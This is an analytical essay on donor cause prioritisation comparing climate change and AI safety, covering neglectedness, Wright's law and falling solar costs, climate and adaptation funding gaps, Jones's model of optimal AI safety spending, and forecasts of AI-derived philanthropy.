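John Halstead, who worked on these questions at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, thinks donors should skip the three factors when they can estimate cost-effectiveness directly. To score tractability, they have to know how much of a problem a 10% increase in resources, say, would solve. If they also know the size of the budget and the value of a solution, they can already work out what an extra dollar does. Halstead treats neglectedness as just one of the things that affect tractability, alongside political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination.

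Halstead cites the economist Lant Pritchett, who compared economic research with a programme that gives direct help to poor households. The programme produced about $1,720 of benefits for every $1,000 spent. Pritchett estimated that employing all the world's economists for 50 years cost about $300 billion, and that China's economic reforms produced an extra $14 trillion. If the economists had raised the chance of those reforms by 4 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $560 billion, or about $1,870 for every $1,000. Pritchett didn't need to know which field was more neglected to make this comparison. But the figure for research is an average over all economists, and the next economist might achieve much less, so we still need to consider diminishing returns.

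Defenders of the three factors reply that the factors are sometimes easier to estimate than the effect of the next dollar. Someone with no idea what $1,000 would do for AI safety might still have a view on what would happen if the field doubled in size. Halstead agrees that the framework can help in such cases but doesn't think people should rely on it for difficult, high-stakes decisions.

Direct estimates are becoming available for climate work. Stein (2026), in *New Research*, describes a Rethink Priorities study that compares climate giving with global health. The study recalculates the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, using values common in effective altruism. Stein thinks effective altruists have overlooked climate mitigation, but also runs Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, and sits on Rethink Priorities'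 board.

A similar estimate for AI safety would have to show how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is much harder to measure than emissions. One way to start is to consider adding a research team of about 30 people and estimate the value of what similar teams achieved in the past year. This would still depend heavily on judgement, but about specific work that a donor could pay for.

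## Do falling clean-technology costs refute diminishing returns to climate spending?

Falling costs do refute diminishing returns for some equipment. In 2024 a dollar spent on solar power bought about ten times as much electricity as in 2010, partly because people had spent so much on solar in between. That is an increasing return, the kind of evidence Feng's argument for solar needed. But solar may not be a good place to give now, because an extra dollar lowers a technology's cost most while the technology is young, and solar is already a huge industry.

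### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a steady percentage each time a factory's cumulative output doubles. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. The usual formula, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives in slightly different notation, is

c = c₀x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the next unit, c₀ is the cost of the first, and b is a constant. The learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling of x, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels it has been about 20%, which makes b about 0.32.

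To find out what a budget buys, we add up the cost of every unit so far. Integrating the formula gives cumulative spending, S:

S = c₀x^(1−b) ÷ (1 − b)

Solving for x shows that the number of units is proportional to S^(1/(1−b)). With b at 0.32, the exponent is about 1.47, so doubling S buys about 2.8 times as many units.

This only works if b is less than 1. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) treats that as the normal case and cites the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks realistic values lie between 0 and 0.5. A learning rate of 20% may not be typical. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), early researchers almost certainly got that figure from an unrepresentative sample of products.

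Suppose an industry has spent $147 million on its first million units, and the next one costs $100. With a 20% learning rate, further spending has these effects:

| Spent so far | Units made so far | Cost of the next unit | Units bought by an extra $1,000 | Fall in unit cost from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $147 million | 1.0 million | $100 | 10 | 0.32% |
| $295 million | 2.8 million | $72 | 14 | 0.16% |
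| $590 million | 7.7 million | $52 | 19 | 0.08% |
| $1,180 million | 21.5 million | $37 | 27 | 0.04% |

### Why the same curve can look logarithmic

If the goal is to get more units built, returns in this example are increasing, because each extra $1,000 buys more units than the last. The exponent η used above is about −0.47 here. An industry with 2,000 times as much cumulative spending as another would get 37 times as many units for its next dollar.

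If the goal is to make the technology cheaper, returns diminish. An extra dollar cuts the unit cost by a fraction b ÷ ((1 − b)S), which is inversely proportional to cumulative spending, S. Each doubling of S lowers the unit cost by the same 28%, which is the logarithmic pattern. Cotton-Barratt lists experience curves, another name for Wright's law, as evidence for logarithmic returns.

A smaller percentage cut in cost isn't necessarily worth less, because it applies to a larger market. If annual sales double whenever cumulative spending does, an extra $1 million saves the following year's buyers the same number of dollars at every stage.

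Neither measure is the same as the good done. A country's first solar farms may replace a lot of gas. Later ones produce most of their electricity during the same sunny hours, so they may replace less gas.

### How far costs have fallen

Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of electricity from new plants fell by around 90% for solar, 70% for onshore wind and 62% for offshore wind between 2010 and 2024. Battery storage costs fell by 93%. A dollar therefore bought about ten times as much solar electricity, three times as much onshore wind electricity and fourteen times as much storage in 2024 as in 2010.

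Most experts didn't expect solar costs to fall so quickly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

Way and colleagues instead extrapolated each technology's record using Wright's law, with error ranges based on how erratic its progress had been. Researchers had already tested this method by using old data on 50 technologies to make about 6,000 forecasts, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

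They concluded that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would probably cost the world $5–12 trillion less than keeping them, depending on how heavily one discounts future savings. This doesn't count any benefit from less warming. They put the chance of a saving at about 80%. If they are right, much of the transition pays for itself and can go ahead without donations.

More recent evidence suggests that costs are falling faster and more broadly for solar than for wind. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the cost of each technology into its main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. Both parts of the cost of solar have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm haven't fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to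 install.

Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. The solar forecast assumes that costs keep falling at a steady rate. But solar's growth has to slow, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. If costs depend on cumulative production rather than time, that slowdown means solar would cost $12–15.

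The minimum for wind deserves some scepticism. Farmer also worked on the 2022 forecasts, which left out such limits because solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the ones modellers assumed. *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), already puts the average for new onshore wind at $33. China weighs heavily in that average because it built three-quarters of the new capacity, and its turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones.

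The same report puts solar at $44 in 2025, unchanged from 2024. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) found that solar's cost rose 0.6% in 2024, even though solar farms became more than 10% cheaper to build. Financing costs and changes in where developers build new plants can cancel out a fall in equipment prices. Cheaper panels therefore don't always mean cheaper electricity, though two flat years don't show that solar has stopped improving.

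### Does buying more make things cheaper?

Wright's law describes a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, imagines an industry in which outside scientific advances cut costs by 20% every two years, however much the industry produces. Each price cut doubles demand, so cumulative output also doubles every two years. Costs therefore fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative output, as Wright's law predicts, but a government that bought more of the product in this industry wouldn't lower its cost.

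Ordinary data rarely settle the question, because output usually grows at a steady rate, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time. The Second World War was an exception because the American military bought what it needed for the battlefield rather than what had recently become cheap, and its orders rose sharply and then fell. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then collapsed, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

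*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used three sets of wartime data to separate the effect of cumulative production from a general trend over time. Production accounted for 67% of the fall in labour per unit, 40% of the fall in the unit costs of more than 500 products, and 46% of the fall in contract prices. The effect varied a lot between products. The factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas solar manufacturers keep changing theirs.

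If the same shares applied to a product with a 20% learning rate, doubling cumulative spending would buy 2.2 to 2.4 times as many units instead of 2.8. Returns would still be increasing, but the number of units would grow only a little faster than spending.

For solar panels, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, took a different approach. They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel in terms of things that engineers can measure, such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory. Then they calculated how much each change had contributed as the cost fell from $29 per watt in 1980 to about $1 in 2012. Finally, they judged what had caused each change:

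| Cause | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research and development | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 22% |
| Learning by doing (small improvements from routine production) | 7% |
| Other | 12% |

So learning from routine production contributed very little to solar's learning curve. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve fitted only to production wrongly attributes improvements that came from research to production.

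Buying panels still mattered, because a growing market gave companies a reason to do research and build larger factories. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity caused about 60% of the fall in cost. This estimate assumes that private companies produced half of the gains from research. If they had produced none, the share would be roughly a third.

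Some of the progress would have happened without a solar industry. Kavlak and colleagues attribute up to 23% of the fall in solar costs to developments elsewhere, mainly in computer chips. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced individual inventions and also found that solar had benefited from advances in semiconductors and electronics.

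*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a learning rate of only 9.2% for electric-car batteries, after allowing for economies of scale, input prices and industry-wide technical progress. At that rate, doubling cumulative spending buys about 2.2 times as many batteries. Even this modest effect can make a subsidy much more powerful, because extra sales lower the price and so lead to more sales. According to EPIC, a University of Chicago energy institute, subsidies alone would raise global electric-car sales by 30%, but subsidies and learning together would raise them by 170%.

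Barwick and colleagues also find that battery makers keep only a small part of the benefit from this learning, while the rest goes to others, including car buyers and people in other countries. Battery makers therefore produce less than would be best for everyone, which is a good argument for subsidising young technologies.

### Technologies that don't get cheaper

Solar's falling cost is unusual. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies hardly change. Oil companies keep getting better at finding and extracting oil, but the easy deposits run out, so prices today are close to those of 140 years ago. Carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. They estimate that relying mainly on nuclear power to replace fossil fuels would cost about $25 trillion more than keeping the current system.

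Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, point to evidence that South Korea learned to build reactors more cheaply despite the bad global record. They also explain why some improvements spread more easily than others. A better way to make a battery can help buyers everywhere, but a construction crew's experience or a faster local permit process mostly helps the next project nearby.

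They examine this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The two main types are made from different materials, and Chinese and Western manufacturers could develop each type separately. If they do, buying one kind in Europe may do little to lower the cost of another in China. Nobody knows the learning rate for any of them because there is so little experience with them. By 2024, companies had announced 520 gigawatts of projects but had made final investment decisions on only 20 gigawatts.

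Even where clean-energy equipment keeps getting cheaper, the systems that support it may not. Solar farms need batteries, backup plants or long power lines to supply a city after dark. IRENA warns that adding more wind and solar power to the grid may raise costs in the short term. This is an ordinary case of diminishing returns, because a grid can absorb the first solar farms easily but later ones need more support.

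So far, cheaper batteries have offset part of this cost. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that round-the-clock power from solar panels and batteries cost $54–82 per megawatt-hour in very sunny regions in 2025, down from over $100 in 2020. Power from new coal plants in China cost $70–85 per megawatt-hour. The comparison would be less favourable to solar in places with long, dark winters.

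### The case for early money

Founders Pledge, the charity adviser where Halstead worked, has long encouraged climate donors to support innovation in neglected technologies, mainly through policy advocacy. Solar's history gives some support to this strategy. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the cost of solar power fell about 1,000-fold between 1957 and 2005 and has fallen another tenfold since. Three of the four tenfold falls therefore came before solar was a large industry.

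A simple model shows how valuable early money could be. Suppose people spend $100 million a year on a new technology, its cost depends only on cumulative production, and its sales depend only on its cost. If a donor pays for an extra $100 million worth, the industry gains an extra year's experience, so all later cost reductions and sales growth happen a year sooner. In an industry with sales of $500 billion a year, the same gift would speed them up by less than two hours.

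If the new technology eventually prevents 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, reaching that point a year sooner prevents about 1 billion tonnes in total. The donor has paid 10 cents a tonne. Even if the technology has only a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding, the expected cost is $5 a tonne.

Advocacy could be cheaper still. If a $1 million campaign has a 2% chance of persuading a government to buy that $100 million worth, the expected purchase is $2 million, twice what the donor could buy directly with the same money.

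These figures are illustrative, and the model's assumptions favour the donor in several ways. If outside research would have lowered the cost anyway, as the wartime data suggest for some products, the gift brings progress forward by less than a year. If another clean technology would have done the same job, the gift prevents fewer emissions. The donor also has to choose a technology before anyone knows whether it will get cheaper, and successes like solar are easier to remember than the many technologies that were never widely adopted.

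The choice is especially hard because nuclear power and carbon capture, two of the technologies that advocates most often call neglected, have had decades of support without the falls in cost that make early spending so valuable. New designs might do better, particularly if factories can mass-produce them, but a donor would be counting on a break from the historical record. Carbon capture may still be worth funding if there is no other way to clean up some cement plants, but the case for it would then rest on need rather than on an expectation that its cost will fall as solar's did.

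The case for donors to fund mature solar is much weaker. Solar farm owners can usually borrow commercially, and one more farm barely affects the cost of the next. Poor countries are a partial exception because their interest rates are often high. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that differences in the cost of capital explain about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries, and about 40% for wind. A guarantee that lowers a developer's interest rate might therefore achieve more than a grant for panels.

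### Is there a learning curve for AI safety?

AI safety research has no equivalent of a solar panel that people can count and price, so nobody can calculate a learning rate for it in the same way. Some of its costs probably fall with experience. A team that builds software for examining the inside of a model can share it with other teams, and cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments for the same money. But a researcher who has solved one problem usually moves on to a different and perhaps harder one, whereas companies make thousands of nearly identical solar panels. Checking each new model for dangerous behaviour is more repetitive, so its costs may be the most likely to fall with practice, provided new models don't become harder to test.

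## Is each problem short of money compared with what it needs?

Climate change is short of money, since the world invests about a quarter of what it would need to limit warming to 1.5°C. AI safety probably is too, but nobody has worked out what solving that problem would cost. The available estimates only cover how much it would be worth spending.

A funding gap is the difference between current spending and the cost of a solution. Some critics of the neglectedness argument think donors should look at this gap rather than at current spending alone.

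### Why a crowded problem can still be underfunded

In the *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, Martin Hare Robertson argued that 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale ignores how much money a problem needs. Every problem that receives $10 billion a year gets the same score, whether a solution would cost $12 billion a year or $5 trillion. Problems that need a lot of expensive equipment therefore look crowded long before they have enough money. Hare Robertson also objected that the scale favours problems where one extra person makes a big difference over those where many people already work but many more would still be useful.

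The main evidence was a UN statement that the world would have to increase its efforts three- to fivefold to keep warming to 1.5°C. That figure describes how much work is left. Returns can fall a long way before the work is finished, so the figure doesn't support Hare Robertson's conclusion that diminishing returns probably hadn't set in yet. If returns are logarithmic, for example, the last dollar of a fivefold increase does only a fifth as much good as the first.

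### What enough climate finance would look like

CPI doesn't calculate the world's needs from scratch. It collects published scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, puts their investment figures on a common basis, and reports an average and a range. The range is wide because the scenarios use different models and assumptions and cover different sectors. Abraham and colleagues give these averages for mitigation:

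- $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030
- $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035
- $9.6 trillion a year from 2036 to 2050

Mitigation finance in the sectors these estimates cover was $1.8 trillion in 2024, or 23% of the first average. The lowest estimate for 2031–35 is $6.2 trillion a year. Mitigation finance would reach that level in 2033 if it kept growing by 15% a year, as it has since 2019. At 2024's growth rate of 7%, it would take about ten years longer. At 2.5%, CPI's estimate of growth in all climate finance for 2025, it would take until the mid-2070s.

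These are gross investment needs, not net costs. They include money that people would have spent anyway, such as most of the price of an electric car bought instead of a petrol one. Way and colleagues' forecasts suggest the whole transition could even save money. A $6 trillion gap therefore doesn't mean someone has to give up $6 trillion a year.

Differences in accounting may also explain why estimates of need vary so much. Hare Robertson used figures from Project Drawdown, which assessed 80 ways of reducing emissions and put their combined cost at $29.6 trillion between 2020 and 2050. CPI's averages add up to about $236 trillion for 2025 to 2050, eight times as much. By Drawdown's figure, the world already invests twice as much each year as it needs to. Drawdown's total probably leaves out much of what people would have spent on conventional equipment anyway.

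The size of the climate funding gap also depends partly on the target chosen, since a target that accepts more warming would need less investment. Scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years, according to Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026).

### Adaptation and the $1.3 trillion goal

The gap is wider for adaptation in developing countries. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that they will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that they received $28–32 billion of public adaptation finance from abroad in 2024, about a tenth of that amount. UNEP's estimate excludes the private sector's own needs, which could double it.

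Governments agreed in 2025 to try to triple this finance, to as much as $120 billion a year. UNEP says that would cover at most 29% of the need, although it is 39% of the $305 billion estimate. The 29% fits a second figure for 2035 that Reuters gives, $420 billion a year, which is probably the same need with inflation included.

The answer also depends on who estimates the need. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) put adaptation needs at $310 billion a year based on models and $365 billion based on countries' own plans. Governments that hope for foreign money may have a reason to make their plans ambitious.

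At the 2024 climate talks, governments called for climate finance to developing countries to reach $1.3 trillion a year by 2035 from all sources, including $300 billion led by developed countries. This is a negotiated target, not an estimate of what a solution costs, and progress towards it depends on which countries and whose money are counted. By CPI's figures, developing countries received about $1.16 trillion in 2024, nearly 90% of the goal, but $737 billion of that was in China. Other developing countries received $426 billion, about a third of the goal, and much of it was their own money.

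### How much would it be worth spending on AI safety?

Stanford economist Charles Jones tackles this question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He models a typical American who can spend income on consumption or on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. Covid-19 partly inspired him. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

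The person has income y, consumes c and spends x on safety, so c + x = y. A single moment of danger comes at the end of the period, and the chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice is to keep spending until the next dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

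s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. The risk is 1%. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times average annual consumption. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

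The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. In the baseline, unlimited spending could remove half of the 1% risk, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. The best share of GDP to spend each year then depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
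| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The usual summary, 1–15% of income, leaves out the runs where optimal spending was zero.

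Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), at least 60 times the $1.7–5.1 billion that donors, governments and AI companies spend on AI safety worldwide. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson that the exact number is unknown but far more than current spending.

### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% looks much too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, removes half of the removable risk, which cuts the chance of death by 0.25 percentage points. Jones values the years a person would have left after the danger at about $7.5 million, so this cut is worth about $19,000. Because returns diminish, the first dollar buys more safety than the average one, but still less than 50 cents' worth, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

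The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model treats ten years as one period and includes ten years of effect from safety spending. But it measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, so it counts the sacrifice as if it lasted only one year.

The simpler calculation holds up better. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari counts a 1% risk to a life worth $10 million as a loss of $100,000, then multiplies by an elasticity of 0.01 to get $1,000 per person. The discussion treats the 0.01 as uncertain. If the $1,000 has to cover all ten years, it comes to $100 a year, or $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans. That is a tenth of what the 1.8% seems to imply, but still 7 to 20 times what the world now spends on AI safety.

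The full model would also support spending if the initial risk were higher. At 10%, the first dollar would buy $3–4 worth of safety. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. So Jones may be right that the world should spend far more, but the precise shares of GDP aren't reliable.

### What adding altruism changes

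In Jones's baseline model, the typical American cares only about themselves. A later extension divides the person's income among their own consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. Countries' spending on life-saving aid indicates how much they value strangers' lives. AI safety would protect about 8 billion people, so a country that values strangers even slightly should spend more on it than it would out of self-interest alone. The extension raises the simple estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

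The larger figure depends on the same guess about how well safety spending works and on current aid budgets, which fell sharply in 2025. If governments care less about strangers than they used to, the calculation also justifies less AI safety spending.

For people who already give a lot away, the extension becomes the familiar rule of funding whatever saves lives most cheaply. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of $10 million. The $10 million reflects what Americans would give up for their own safety, while the $5,000 is the price of saving someone else. A government deciding whether to tax its citizens for AI safety can reasonably use the $10 million figure, but a donor choosing between charities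 needs to know what each charity achieves per dollar, which Jones assumes instead of estimating.

### What the critics question

Another commenter on the same post thought this was what was missing. People in AI safety often accuse one another of making the risk worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, which in Jones's terms would mean an elasticity below zero.

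Lashkari questions what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew that staying at home reduced infections and could see what they were giving up. Most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops, so they could delay its benefits. Lashkari also warns that surveys of AI risk may be distorted by overconfidence and by how their questions are framed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* makes the more basic objection that models like Jones's assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would harm people, and leave out the possibility that it would have reasons to help them.

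In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more in AI safety but doubts that governments will. A country that pays for AI safety protects everyone else too, so each has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier compares AI with asteroids. American spending of about $3 billion reduced the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years by roughly 0.0012 percentage points. If returns are constant, that saved about 4,000 expected lives at $0.75 million each. By Jones's method, the government should have been willing to pay ten times as much per life.

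So governments seem to spend less on extinction risks than the value they place on a life implies, even when the technology is well understood and the public supports it. The method may overstate how much people want to spend. But Shulman and Thornley also conclude, from a standard cost-benefit analysis that gives no special weight to future generations, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

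### Why nobody has costed a solution

An engineer can estimate the cost of a clean electricity system by listing the solar farms, batteries and power lines it needs and looking up their prices. No such list exists for AI safety, because researchers disagree about which problems remain and have no agreed test for when the work is finished. Some proposals avoid this difficulty by setting a share of spending, such as a third of AI research budgets, instead of estimating the cost.

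Models don't settle how much money AI safety needs, because their results depend on assumptions about safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan describes these results as conditional on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the real probability.

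The risk falls by about a third in both Gan's first case and Jones's baseline. If the developer's services were worth $100 billion a year, Gan's reduction would cost about $17 billion over the 18 months. Jones's would cost nearly $50 trillion, or 15.8% of American GDP for ten years. The models describe different risks and policies, but the costs differ by a factor of almost 3,000, which shows how little anyone knows about how much money AI safety needs.

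### When does a gap make the next dollar valuable?

A problem can have a large funding gap even if an extra dollar would achieve very little. Suppose machines could remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air at $600 a tonne, and none of this work has been funded. The gap would be the full $6 trillion cost, but a $1 million gift would remove fewer than 1,700 tonnes.

The gap is more informative when each dollar buys the same amount of progress. Drawdown's figures work out at $29.6 trillion for 1,034 billion tonnes, or about $29 a tonne. If every tonne cost that much, $1 million would prevent about 35,000 tonnes of emissions whether the world had already paid for a quarter of the work or three-quarters. With logarithmic returns, the same $1 million would achieve only a third as much at the three-quarter point as at the one-quarter point. Hare Robertson's argument is strongest when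 returns are constant, because a large budget then doesn't make the next dollar less useful as long as some work remains. But even then, a donor learns from the gap only that there is more to fund. How much good a gift does depends on the price per tonne, which in practice varies widely between projects.

A donation can do more good where the funding gap is small if a project has to be finished before it provides any benefit. Suppose a flood barrier costs $50 million, prevents $200 million of damage and is useless until it is complete. If the town has raised $49 million, another $1 million completes the barrier and prevents all of that damage. If the town has raised only $10 million, another $1 million leaves it $39 million short. Even if that gift raises the chance of completion by one percentage point, its expected benefit is $2 million, a hundredth as much. A donor who wants to help with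 adaptation may therefore do more good by looking for nearly funded projects than by looking for the country with the largest gap.

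## Can the AI safety field use much more money?

AI safety could probably use several times its current budget, but perhaps not as soon as the money arrives. People who became rich through AI companies have promised to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. If 2% of that went to AI safety each year, the field would receive about five times what donors plan to give it in 2026. Many grants pay for work that takes years, so donors have to consider how neglected the field will be as well as how neglected it is now.

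### The promised fortunes

The best-known forecast is by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three sources:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion at the time, so its stake was worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion.
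- Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too, and the company adds matching gifts. Ransohoff put these at $60 billion.

That makes $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they will give $37 billion a year to all causes, about 6% of what Americans already give to charity. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%, they will give over $100 billion a year.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 put a public price on its part of this. The company sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) had also announced a new fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares. Using the share counts and estimates in Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the forecast can be updated:

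| Source | Estimate in May 2026 | At the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $167–220 billion |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic employees, with matching | $60 billion | about $66 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | $70 billion |
| **Total** | **$370 billion** | **about $415–470 billion** |

(The lower figure for the OpenAI Foundation is its own valuation at the end of 2025.)

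These values change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 on their third. By 4 December they traded about 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026). A $10 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by $13.5 billion, nearly nine times what donors plan to give to AI safety in 2026.

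The listing also made it clearer when the money could become available. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving.

### Will the donors give it away?

The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and Anthropic's stock market filing describes it as voluntary and revocable. But *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help control the company, so they don't need to keep the shares to retain their influence.

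The record of similar promises is poor. Many technology billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, but critics say most signers haven't yet followed through (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement about AI money with the earlier excitement about the pledge, and predicts that AI money will also be less transformative than people expect.

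Ransohoff's 10% may be too high as well. Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year for all causes. The OpenAI Foundation has given even more slowly so far. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, or 0.6% of its assets, according to 凤凰网's figures. But the foundation is only starting to give on this scale. If it became a private foundation, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger expects, it would have to pay out about 5% a year, or $8 billion.

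Reich and Berger disagree about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose charities later. Reich worries that newly rich employees will leave money in these funds for decades, because the law doesn't require any payout. Berger replies that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Both could be right, since the average could be 20% even if many accounts pay out nothing.

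Reich also says the forecast could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years may want to spend their money before it does.

Berger has used a figure of $40 billion a year, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's calculation again, so it isn't independent confirmation.

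### How much would go to AI safety?

Nobody has promised a share for AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge in an essay that stressed the danger of extreme inequality. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon give to a savings programme for American children. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes is AI resilience, which covers much more than AI safety.

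Anthropic says it does its safety research inside the company because the research also has commercial value. It says the new fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. The company's recent outside commitments also suggest that AI safety may get a small share of the fund. Canelakes lists $440 million of these commitments: $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship programme, $50 million for charities near San Francisco, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

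Individual employees may have different priorities from the company. Many people in AI safety know Anthropic staff personally. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to the field, but he doesn't expect most of the new donors to follow Coefficient's advice.

### A model of the bottleneck

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, built a scenario model that tries to estimate both how much of this money would reach AI safety and how much the field could use. It has four main steps:

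1. Add up the assets. The total is $311 billion, including $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders.
2. Estimate when the owners could turn their shares into cash. For both of these pools, the big jump comes in 2028.
3. Estimate how much they would pay out each year and what share would go to AI safety, strictly defined. In the base case, $3.7 billion a year comes from the founders and $3.2 billion from the foundation. The total is $6.84 billion, 31 times the $0.22 billion that the model gives for the whole field in 2025.
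4. Estimate how much the field could spend responsibly. In 2028 that is only $0.92 billion.

The last step is to estimate absorptive capacity, the amount of new money a field can spend in a year without a sharp fall in quality. In the model, about $20 billion accumulates unspent between 2028 and 2032. Capacity catches up in 2033 and reaches $14.9 billion a year by 2035. To reach that level, capacity must grow by about 50% a year from 2028.

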